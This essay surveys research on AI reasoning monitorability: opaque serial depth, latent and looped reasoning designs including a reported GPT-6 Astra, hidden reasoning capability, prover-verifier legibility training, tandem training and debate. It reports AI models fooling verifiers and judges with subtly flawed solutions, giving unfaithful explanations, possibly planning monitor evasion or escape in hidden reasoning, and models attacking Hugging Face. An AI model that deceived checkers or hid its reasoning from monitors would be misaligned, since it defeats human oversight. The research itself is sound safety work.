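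The claim that a single pass can't follow the cups at every length depends on an assumption about circuits that most complexity theorists accept. The results also describe what a network with ideal settings could do as questions get longer, so we can't infer from them how hard a question a particular model can answer without writing.

### Measuring the unwritten part

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) named the limit "opaque serial depth" in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It is the longest chain of dependent steps that a system can run without passing through something readable. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run through 60,000 layers in sequence, but a reader sees a token after every 60. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want AI systems to have a high total depth and a low opaque depth.

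Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, made the measure more precise. They work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They count operations that each combine two numbers into one, and for a standard transformer they get roughly

depth ≈ L × (4 × log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, and S is the length of the text. (They round the logarithms up.) Take an invented model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per token and a text of 131,072 tokens. Its depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling d adds only about 5%, and doubling the length of the text adds about 1%. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but developers of open models have added few layers in recent years. None of the open models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. If the invented model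 could feed its internal state back to itself 1,000 times without writing, its depth would be about 5 million.

These figures depend on what counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned to use them by imitating human material and developers have not turned them into a code for something else. They made the standard lenient so that anyone who knows a model's design can calculate its depth before training. Even R1-Zero's mixed languages and GPT-5's "Ear illusions" meet it. The measure therefore gives an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do between words, but does not show whether a person could follow the words.

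For some designs, the calculated opaque depth depends almost entirely on whether researchers count what the model passes between steps as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a block of text and revises it over several rounds. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if what it passes between rounds is unreadable, and 1.1 times if it is readable.

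### Coconut: feeding internal states back

The first well-known attempt to remove the limit came from Meta. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". Coconut feeds the numbers from the model's top layer straight back in as the next input, without turning them into a token. After a set number of these latent steps, the model returns to words and gives its answer.

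This lets the model pass along far more information. The researchers used GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most 16 bits. GPT-2's internal state has 768 numbers, which at 16 bits each could carry about 12,000 bits.

Training begins with written solutions. In later stages, latent steps replace the written steps one at a time, starting with the first, as *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes in a comparison of such methods. Hao's team also trained a version that dropped the written steps in the same stages but put nothing in their place.

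| Task | Written reasoning | Coconut | Same stages, no latent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8k) | 42.9% | 34.1% | 21.6% |
| Simple logic with invented categories (ProntoQA) | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Logic that requires search (ProsQA) | 77.5% | 97.0% | 95.5% |

Coconut scored almost 9 points lower than written reasoning in math, about the same on simple logic problems, and almost 20 points higher on problems that required search. It also took fewer steps, about 8 per math problem compared with 25 written tokens. But on the search problems, the version without latent steps (last column) did almost as well as Coconut, so most of the improvement came from the staged training. In math, latent steps did help, but less than writing did.

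### Several options in one state

The search problems give statements such as "every A is a B" and ask which of two categories something belongs to. Many chains of statements don't lead to the answer, and a model that writes down one step is committed to it. Hao and colleagues argue that an internal state can hold several possible next steps, so Coconut explores them at the same time.

They tested this by interrupting the model after a latent step and having it continue in words. The probabilities of the next words showed which categories it was considering. Early on, the model gave substantial probability to several categories, and after more latent steps it concentrated on fewer. They also decoded the first latent state from the math problem that Levy and colleagues used, in which James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. That state translated into both "180" and "9", the results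 of the first steps of two valid methods, 3 × 60 and 3 × 3.

This is good evidence that one state can hold several options, but weaker evidence that the model works on all of them, because an ordinary model also gives several next words some probability before it picks one. Wu and colleagues studied a related method, Soft Thinking, which feeds a blend of the most likely next words back into the model. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025), they found that models mostly follow the strongest word in the blend. But those models had not been trained to use blends, whereas Coconut had been trained on its own internal states.

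### Looping a block of layers

A second design adds depth inside each forward pass. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model with 3.5 billion parameters and eight layers. Two layers read the input, a block of four runs repeatedly, and two produce the output. With 32 loops, each token passes through

2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers,

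although the model stores the weights of only eight. Each loop receives the original input again along with the previous loop's result. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training, so a user can choose how many to run. They trained on ordinary text and needed no worked examples of latent reasoning.

More loops helped a lot on some tests. Accuracy on easy science questions rose from 35% with one loop to 70% with 32, and on harder ones from 24% to 38%. On a broad test of school and professional subjects, it rose only from 24% to 31%, where random guessing would score 25%. Most of the improvement came within the first 16 loops. The researchers call the model a proof of concept and trained only one at this scale.

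In *Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (2025), however, Lu and colleagues had the same model solve math problems without writing out its working. Adding loops raised its accuracy only slightly, and it remained far less accurate than models that wrote down their steps.

A looped model can still write reasoning text. Looping multiplies the length of its hidden chain by the number of loops, but the chain ends whenever the model writes a token. In Coconut, the hidden chain grows with every latent step.

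### Where these designs stood in late 2026

Newer designs combine hidden and written reasoning. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) feed each chosen token back into the model together with the internal state that produced it. Their billion-parameter models matched or nearly matched standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning. A person reading the output would see ordinary sentences and no sign of the unreadable internal states passed along with them.

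Among leading deployed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the most closely associated with such designs. In early September 2026 The Information reported that part of Astra loops its layers. Fortune's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) says that OpenAI researchers called the report alarmist and said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That comes close to confirming the report. But according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI denied that Astra's thinking happens in a hidden layer. The two statements are compatible if Astra loops only a little and still reasons mainly in text.

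*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that the depth of computation in Astra and OpenAI's other frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That rules out anything like Coconut with hundreds of latent steps. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They estimate that even a doubling equals years of ordinary growth in depth.

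Astra may not be the only model that repeats layers, since the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes that Nanbeige 4.2 does too. He adds that this looping does not in itself suppress written reasoning. A looped model may need to write less, but so may a bigger model without loops.

### What models can solve without writing

Researchers measure how well a model reasons without writing words by telling it to answer at once, checking that it writes no reasoning, and giving it tasks that take people different lengths of time. The model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that it completes successfully half the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models' time horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

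The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar jump in mathematics. Astra, without writing out its working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested earlier could do this for problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this to mental arithmetic.

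The estimate of 15 to 40 minutes is shaky. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so it failed too rarely for the researchers to find the limit of its ability. They added ten imaginary sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered their estimate on the short-answer tasks from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. One reader objected that they had no independent evidence for the assumption. They replied that Astra already fails at many shorter puzzles, which makes success on day-long tasks unlikely. The reply is reasonable, but it gives no basis for choosing how many imaginary sets to add.

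The scores on individual tasks are firmer evidence.

| Task, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
| Doctoral-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

In the look-up task, each answer determines where the model looks next, so the task tests dependent steps directly. Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten look-ups. But Astra is still poor at sudoku and KenKen, where a person tries a number, sees what follows and often has to backtrack. Its time horizon was about 24 minutes for competition math but only 15 seconds for KenKen. So a single time horizon in human minutes is a poor guide to what Astra can work out without writing down its reasoning.

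The researchers also added the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the questions as filler. Adding 500 of them raised Astra's score in competition math by about 12 points. The numbers contain no information about the problem, and the network processes them in parallel, so they hardly lengthen the longest chain of steps. They probably help by giving the model more capacity to work on parts of the problem at the same time. The length of that chain is therefore not the only limit on unwritten reasoning. On one test of strategic reasoning, though, adding ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

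Larger models can generally do more reasoning without writing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) reports that models which predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing, and that some changes in architecture help too. Scale usually improves prediction, so unwritten reasoning will probably improve even if developers never add a loop. By Sheffield's formula, making a model wider barely increases its depth, so a larger model must be using its layers better, perhaps by recalling results that a smaller one has to work out. It is unclear how much of Astra's jump came from its architecture, though Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed significantly.

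This matters for monitoring because a model can leave a plan out of its text if the plan fits in one pass. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and takes this to mean that evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. But one reader of the time-horizon post argued that even four minutes of planning is enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help. Another replied that an hour isn't enough to plan a way past good monitors, but doubted that companies would be competent enough to build such monitors. The comparison with a person is rough because a model may be quick at math and slow at planning, but this difference matters less the faster unwritten reasoning improves.

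### Translating latent reasoning back into words

Researchers might recover the reasoning in looping and latent steps by using tools like those that already translate ordinary models' internal activity into text. Early results are mixed. Hao's team decoded "180" and "9" from Coconut, but those are single numbers from a short problem.

Lu and colleagues tried to follow Geiping's model through an arithmetic problem loop by loop. They converted its state into likely words, both directly and after passing it through the model's final layers. If the model calculated step by step, an intermediate result should have become likely before the final answer did. They found only limited evidence of this. The two methods also disagreed, and the same state could look meaningful or meaningless depending on the method and the layer, so a monitor could not rely on these translations.

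Better tools may help, but a state that holds several half-finished options may have no accurate short description. Training a translator harder also raises the risk that its output becomes a private code. Sheffield and colleagues don't count a translator's output as readable if developers have strongly optimised it to encode internal states.

### Will developers adopt these designs?

AISI asked 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities about the future of oversight. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published the results in *Loss of Oversight* in May 2026. The experts' unresolved disagreements included the future of latent reasoning. Some of the considerations on each side became more concrete later that year.

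Lower computing costs favour the adoption of looped models. Kahn cites studies in which they matched standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power. Looping alone saves memory, not computation, because every pass through a layer still has to run. The computing savings therefore depend on getting equally good results from a smaller model or shorter texts. According to *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (2025), extra loops also use no additional memory or context, whereas written reasoning uses both. Companies may also prefer unwritten reasoning because it leaves no reasoning texts for competitors to train their own models on.

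Ordinary models, however, are convenient to train. The developer already has the whole training text, so the network can process every token in parallel. If a model feeds its internal state from each step into the next, the steps have to run one after another. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by introducing the feedback only late in training and mostly limiting it to a few passes. Written reasoning also already gives a model as much depth as it needs, so a company may gain only speed from having it reason without writing.

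Companies would also lose a way to investigate what their models did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that investigators could reconstruct how OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 largely because they could read the models' reasoning. Several experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent it would set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard.

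Limited looping now seems more likely to spread than a sudden switch to wordless models, because it saves money and each increase looks small. In December, AISI reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Redwood Research (2026) wants companies to publish externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their designs allow. Outsiders could then track each increase, which they can't do for Astra while OpenAI keeps the number of layers and loops secret.

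## Training models to write solutions a weaker checker can verify

A model may be able to write an argument for its answer that people can check, even if nobody can follow how it reached that answer. Developers can train for this by rewarding solutions that a much weaker model can verify. Kirchner and colleagues tested the idea at OpenAI in July 2024, building on a game that Cem Anil and others proposed in 2021. They used grade-school word problems, which are easy but have known answers, so they could count every mistake.

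### The prover and the verifier

A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scores how likely each one is to be correct. Both came from the GPT-4 family. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

Scores range from 0 to 1. Ideally, the pair would be complete, meaning that every solution from the helpful prover is correct and scores 1, and sound, meaning that every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind scores 0.

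Soundness is harder to achieve because it covers misleading solutions that no model has written yet, so the researchers also trained the prover to attack the verifier. The prompt gave the prover a "helpful" role half the time and a "sneaky" role the other half. In the sneaky role, it had to "introduce a subtle flaw that changes the solution" without pointing it out.

### One round of training

Each round starts with the verifier. It sees pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one incorrect, and training lowers

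loss = −ln σ(score of correct solution − score of incorrect solution),

where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−t). (In practice the scores can be any number, and a small extra term keeps them near zero.) If the correct solution scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

Next, the researchers train the prover. It writes several solutions to a problem in either the helpful or the sneaky role, and the researchers subtract the group's average score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average earns −1. For a solution above the average, the helpful prover gains the adjusted score if the solution is correct and loses that amount if it is wrong, while the sneaky prover gains it if the solution is wrong and loses it if it is correct. Here is an invented group of four solutions.

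| Solution | Verifier's score | Adjusted score | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets a lower reward for a correct solution that the verifier scores poorly (−1) than for a wrong one that it scores slightly favourably (−0.5). The researchers chose this design because a reward that put correctness first worked less well. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers soon wrote in different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

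The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. For the next round, the researchers restart from the original models but add the new solutions to the verifier's training examples, so the sneaky prover has to find new ways to fool the verifier.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is therefore 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover worked out Shawna's age correctly but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, getting 75.

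The error in another third-round solution is harder to catch. Two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The sneaky prover wrote that 1,150 ÷ 400 = 3.25 and rounded up to 4 gallons, or $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and owe $75 each. Everything else in the solution is right, including the reason for rounding up.

### What the theorem leaves out

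In the ideal version of this game, the verifier commits to a way of scoring, and the provers respond with whatever gets them the highest reward. The players are in equilibrium if none of them can gain by changing strategy, given this order of play. Kirchner and colleagues proved that such an equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold.

At equilibrium, the verifier is sound, meaning that no wrong solution can score above zero. The verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions it receives. If some other wrong solution could score above zero, the sneaky prover would get a higher reward by switching to it, so the players would not have been in equilibrium.

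Several of the theorem's assumptions don't hold in practice. The theorem assumes that a prover can give any solution to any problem and always gives the same one for a given problem, but a language model has limited abilities and its output is partly random. The theorem also assumes that the reward always ranks the right kind of answer highest, which the reward used in training doesn't do. Finally, training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

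The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss, which requires judging every solution perfectly. A small model cannot do that. Even if the verifier were perfect, an answer with no reasoning would satisfy both conditions as well as a clear derivation would. So the theorem gives little reason to expect legible solutions, and the case for the method depends on the experiments.

### The legibility tax

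To test legibility, the researchers asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. They made 15,983 judgments, after the researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance. The researchers also left out problems that a prover always or never solved in 128 attempts, about a third of the total in each round, so the test covers problems of moderate difficulty for the model.

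When the researchers trained the prover only for correct answers, it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary, people made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as they did checking the original model's. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

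Checkability training brought people's accuracy back to its starting level. But the helpful prover solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness, according to the summary in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). This 20-point gap is the legibility tax. OpenAI says the method kept half of the improvement from training for correctness, which would put the original model at about 40%.

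Training for legibility may reduce accuracy by less than 20 points. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it was the same network as the sneaky prover, which was learning to get answers wrong. The reward also penalized correct solutions that the verifier doubted. A developer could stop training for correctness early, while the solutions are less accurate but still readable. Kirchner and colleagues also had people judge solutions from an earlier point in that training, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

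The experiment shows fairly convincingly that people could check the helpful prover's solutions, but its evidence on deception is weaker. The paper's abstract reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, which would mean that tricks learned against a small model also work on people. This finding comes from a pilot study with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over about a month. The researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the result. Fatigue would have produced the same decline, and learning could have hidden a larger one.

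### Why the verifier must be weaker, but not too weak

The training worked when the verifier's initial training used between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 as much computation as the prover's. At 1/10,000, it became unstable. One prover trained with a verifier that small answered the question about Shawna's father with a long series of promises to "define some useful concepts", and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. The verifier was probably too weak to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, so the prover could learn nothing useful from it. Roytburg's smallest checker, which did little better than guessing, would have the same problem.

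Training failed differently when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model much like itself. A strong verifier may also be able to follow terse or messy solutions, so training rewards clear writing less.

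Both failures could instead be due to poor settings. The researchers tuned the mix of training examples only for the verifier 1/1,000 the size of the solution-writing model, then used the same mix for the other verifiers. The human test of the equal-sized verifier was also part of the flawed pilot.

Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack finished verifiers. After the first round, none fooled the 1/100 verifier within 8,000 training steps, while the 1/1,000 verifier stayed vulnerable to some attacks until the fifth round. Other attacks might still succeed, and because soundness was defined only for provers of the same kind, a verifier that withstands today's model may not withstand its successor.

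### Giving the two jobs to two models

The prover in this experiment had to use the same text to work out the answer and to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating these jobs, and Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, tried it in February 2026. They first trained a solver only for correctness. They then kept it fixed and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. A sneaky version of the translator was given the correct answer and wrote convincing solutions that ended in a different one.

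The solver and translator were versions of Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, and the verifier was Qwen2-1.5B. Kim and Lee tested accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained for both | 22.3% |

The translator's final answer matched the solver's on 99.8% of the problems. By these numbers, the tax had disappeared. Training one model for both jobs had lowered accuracy by almost 35 points, while adding a translator lowered it by a tenth of a point, or one problem.

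However, much of this follows from the set-up. The prompt gives the translator the solver's final answer and tells it to end with that answer, so 99.8% agreement shows little more than that the translator can copy a number. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. This is much narrower than faithfulness as defined here, because it doesn't require the translation to report the solver's reasoning.

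The comparison with a single prover is also unfair. The translator could read the solver's full working before it wrote, but the single prover had to produce a checkable solution straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may have been another main cause of the tax. With a private draft, the single prover might have done nearly as well as the two models, so it would be misleading to credit the split for all 35 points.

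It is less clear whether the translations were easier to check, because no human readers judged them. Kim and Lee say that the translations generally became shorter and better structured. In their example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver correctly added 42 and 126 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translation includes the 42 and the 126, followed by "Answer: 168". It leaves out the addition, the step that the original, untrained model had missed.

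The sneaky translator's version has almost the same working but ends with "Answer: 126 books". A reader who compares the two has to notice the missing step and do the sum herself. This example shows that training for a verifier's approval can make a solution shorter without making it easier to check, though it doesn't show how common such gaps are.

The split also does nothing to make wrong answers easier to spot. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator still had to argue for those answers. In training, an unconvincing translation of a wrong answer scored −2, while the most convincing one in a group of four scored no lower than about −1.7. The translator therefore had no incentive to reveal the solver's mistakes. The verifier was supposed to catch them, but Kim and Lee don't report how often it did.

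### Justifying an answer and reporting how it was reached

A translator's job is to justify an answer, not to report how a model found it. Suppose a model asked to factor 2,021 answers 43 × 47. Anyone can check this by multiplying, and the check is just as good whether the model tried hundreds of numbers, recalled the answer from its training data or guessed. A complete record of the model's failed attempts would be faithful but would not make the answer more certain.

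Kirchner and colleagues draw the same distinction and think that correctness matters more than understanding, especially when the stakes are high. That is reasonable for an arithmetic problem, but not for checking whether a model has been cheating or has a hidden aim. Emmons and colleagues point out that a monitor can catch a harmful plan only if the reasoning text contains the incriminating part, which a polished argument for the answer would leave out.

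The translator's prompt includes an instruction to give "the exact same reasoning" as the solver, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the translator follows it. If the solver guessed, the translator can supply a derivation the solver never performed. Claude's explanation of how it adds 36 and 59 was also a good justification of the answer but a false account of how Claude computed it, though nobody had trained Claude to produce such explanations.

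Researchers can test for some of this. *CoTranslator* (2026), which also trains a model to rewrite solutions, includes a checklist for spotting reasoning that starts from the answer. The checks are whether the text plugs in the target answer, uses it to guide the search or makes an unsupported jump, and whether it ever derives the answer independently. The library translation would probably fail because it jumps to 168. But a text could pass every check and still be unrelated to how the solver worked.

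Keeping the models separate helps with monitoring, though. If one model writes both its reasoning and the graded solution, rewarding a pleasing solution may also change its private reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among the ways developers might lose the ability to monitor reasoning text. Kirchner and colleagues worried that rewarding a model's own reasoning for legibility could teach it to hide its intentions. With a fixed solver, training the translator can't affect the solver's text, so a monitor can read the original while a user reads the translation. DeepSeek, by contrast, applied its language reward to the reasoning itself.

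### Letting a weaker model take over

Another way to keep a model legible is to train it to write solutions jointly with a weaker model. In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) paired a "senior" model in training with a fixed "junior" one. A coin flip decided which model wrote each word. The senior was rewarded only if the joint solution ended with the right answer, so it had to write text that the junior could continue without going wrong.

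In their main example, the senior had learned to repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation the junior didn't use. Within 20 training updates, the share of the senior's solutions with this notation fell from 99% to 0%, though nobody had told the senior that the notation was a problem. The senior started at 39% accuracy and the junior at 24%. West and colleagues say the senior stayed above the junior's level, but that would be true even if it had lost most of its lead.

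In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, using competition mathematics. The junior was a frozen copy of the senior, taken before training. Working alone, the senior did about as well as a model given ordinary outcome training, so the method caused no measurable loss in performance.

They then had the senior and junior take turns writing a step each, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded. The tandem-trained model kept 99.8% of the score it got by itself, compared with 94.3% for the model with ordinary training. During training, they still switched writers at every word, because if they switched only at the end of a sentence, the senior could keep writing by never ending one.

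These results suggest that a model can learn to solve harder problems without drifting far from language that an earlier version of itself can use. That matters because Jiao and colleagues cite evidence that some of the gains from outcome training come from the places where a model departs most from its original wording. They also mention a report that GPT-6 Astra uses an algebraic shorthand it invented to plan its moves in certain puzzle games.

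But the junior's success doesn't prove that it followed the senior's reasoning, as the researchers acknowledge. It might have corrected the senior's errors or worked out parts of the problem independently. Their other measure of legibility is how well the junior predicts the senior's next token. The average prediction error was about 9% lower after tandem training, but it didn't change on the AIME problems. Predictable text isn't necessarily easy to check either, since a junior may easily predict mistakes that it often makes itself. Both models also have to run for every token of a training text, which roughly doubles the computation needed to generate it when they are the same size.

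### Rewarding the proof itself

All these experiments used problems with a short final answer. A proof task may have no such answer, so a developer has to reward the argument itself. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with a much larger model in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor gaps and 0 if they had fatal errors, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict those scores.

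The verifier also had to list the faults it found, but it could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. To prevent this, the researchers added a second checker, a meta-verifier, which judged whether the listed faults were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier's rating of the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

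The model that wrote the proofs had to grade them too. If both texts have the right format, its reward is

0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own grade) × (quality of its criticism).

If the model writes a fatally flawed proof and says so, with good reasons, it gets a reward of 0.24. If it claims that the same proof is perfect, it gets 0. A perfect proof that the model grades accurately gets 1. The model therefore has an incentive to admit mistakes, but a much stronger one to find a correct proof.

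The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians confirmed these results. There was no obvious legibility tax here, because the model's output was the checkable argument itself.

The method required expert labour and substantial computing. Experts had to grade proofs and criticisms until an automatic process replaced them for the last two rounds of training. On the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, a total of 4,096 checks before any revision. It then wrote up to 512 revised proofs in each of up to 16 rounds of revision. A proof passed if the model found no fault in any of its 64 checks.

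In Shao and colleagues' final experiments, the same model wrote and checked the proofs, so the experiments didn't test whether a weaker reader could follow them. Kirchner and colleagues had found that legibility was poor when the verifier was as large as the prover. The prompt asked for proofs that were "exceptionally comprehensive and easy-to-follow", but Shao and colleagues didn't measure how easily people followed them. Formal proof, the strictest kind of checking, avoids the risk that the writer and checker will miss the same errors, because its checker is a small fixed program.

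### Tests and critics outside mathematics

In programming, a model can support its work with tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests for them. A good test is one that a known correct program passes and a faulty program fails. A user can then run the tests without reading the code. However, training requires known correct programs, and the trained model tests its own work, so it may overlook the same unusual case in both the program and the tests.

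A model's defence of its own answer can make a judge less reliable. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems, with no additional training. When the stronger model also argued for its solution, the judge became more likely to agree with it, whether or not the solution was correct.

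In three of the five pairs of models tested, adding an independent critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with giving the judge only the defence. The score reflects both accepting correct solutions and rejecting wrong ones, and most of the gain came from rejecting wrong ones. A single critique produced almost all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

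In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judge also checked much less once it had a critic's response, which it treated as testimony to be summarised. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues say, but a developer can easily measure beforehand whether a critic is better than the judge.

Training against a judge is riskier when no correct answers are available. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B, given enough training, found ways to fool much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. So soundness can fail even when the checker is the more capable model. Kirchner and colleagues could add each new trick to the verifier's training because they knew which solutions were wrong. Without known answers, a developer may not notice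 that the model has fooled the judge.

### The cost of checking every part

If an argument is too long to check as a whole, a model could split it into smaller claims, but checking all of them soon takes a lot of work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that if each claim is split into q smaller ones, and this is done d times, the last round produces q^d claims. For example, splitting each claim into five over four rounds produces 625 claims in the last round.

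People also make mistakes on simple checks, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says most work on verification ignores. Suppose all 625 claims are true and a reader wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently of one another. If the argument needs every claim, the chance that she accepts it is

0.99^625 ≈ 0.002.

She would reject a good argument 998 times out of 1,000. The same error rate would matter little for an argument that needs only a majority of its claims to be true, such as a survey of published studies. She could also recheck each claim she rejects, but this would take more time and make her more likely to accept a false one.

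*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* looks for ways to avoid checking most of the claims. In a debate, for instance, an opponent can point the judge to the part it considers wrong. This saves a lot of work if the opponent can find the mistake, but a judge who checks only the disputed part relies on the opponent to catch any mistakes elsewhere.

Training a model to split up tasks well is also difficult. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) points out that developers can often check the final result but seldom have a correct answer for a subtask the model invented. Asking a separate judge about every subtask takes too many resources in a large tree of them. The paper's method, SERA, trains the model to judge its own subtasks, which also made it better at solving them. This removes the need for an outside judge, but a reader who can't check the subtasks herself has to trust the model's opinion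 of its own work.

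## OpenAI's library of AI-written proofs compared with human mathematics

With a formal proof, people don't have to check a long argument part by part, but anyone who wants to know why the theorem holds still has to read it. In autumn 2026 OpenAI published enough AI-written mathematics, much of it in Lean, for outsiders to measure how it differs from human mathematics.

### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published ten results in August. A model produced the arguments, and staff helped prepare the papers and formalize the proofs, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 8 September the company announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, Quanta's weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, that 10,000 AI agents produced the proof.

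The largest release followed on 6 October, with 722 papers on 372 open problems, roughly one in eleven of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. These results took far less computing than the Navier–Stokes proof. According to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026), most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking (OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

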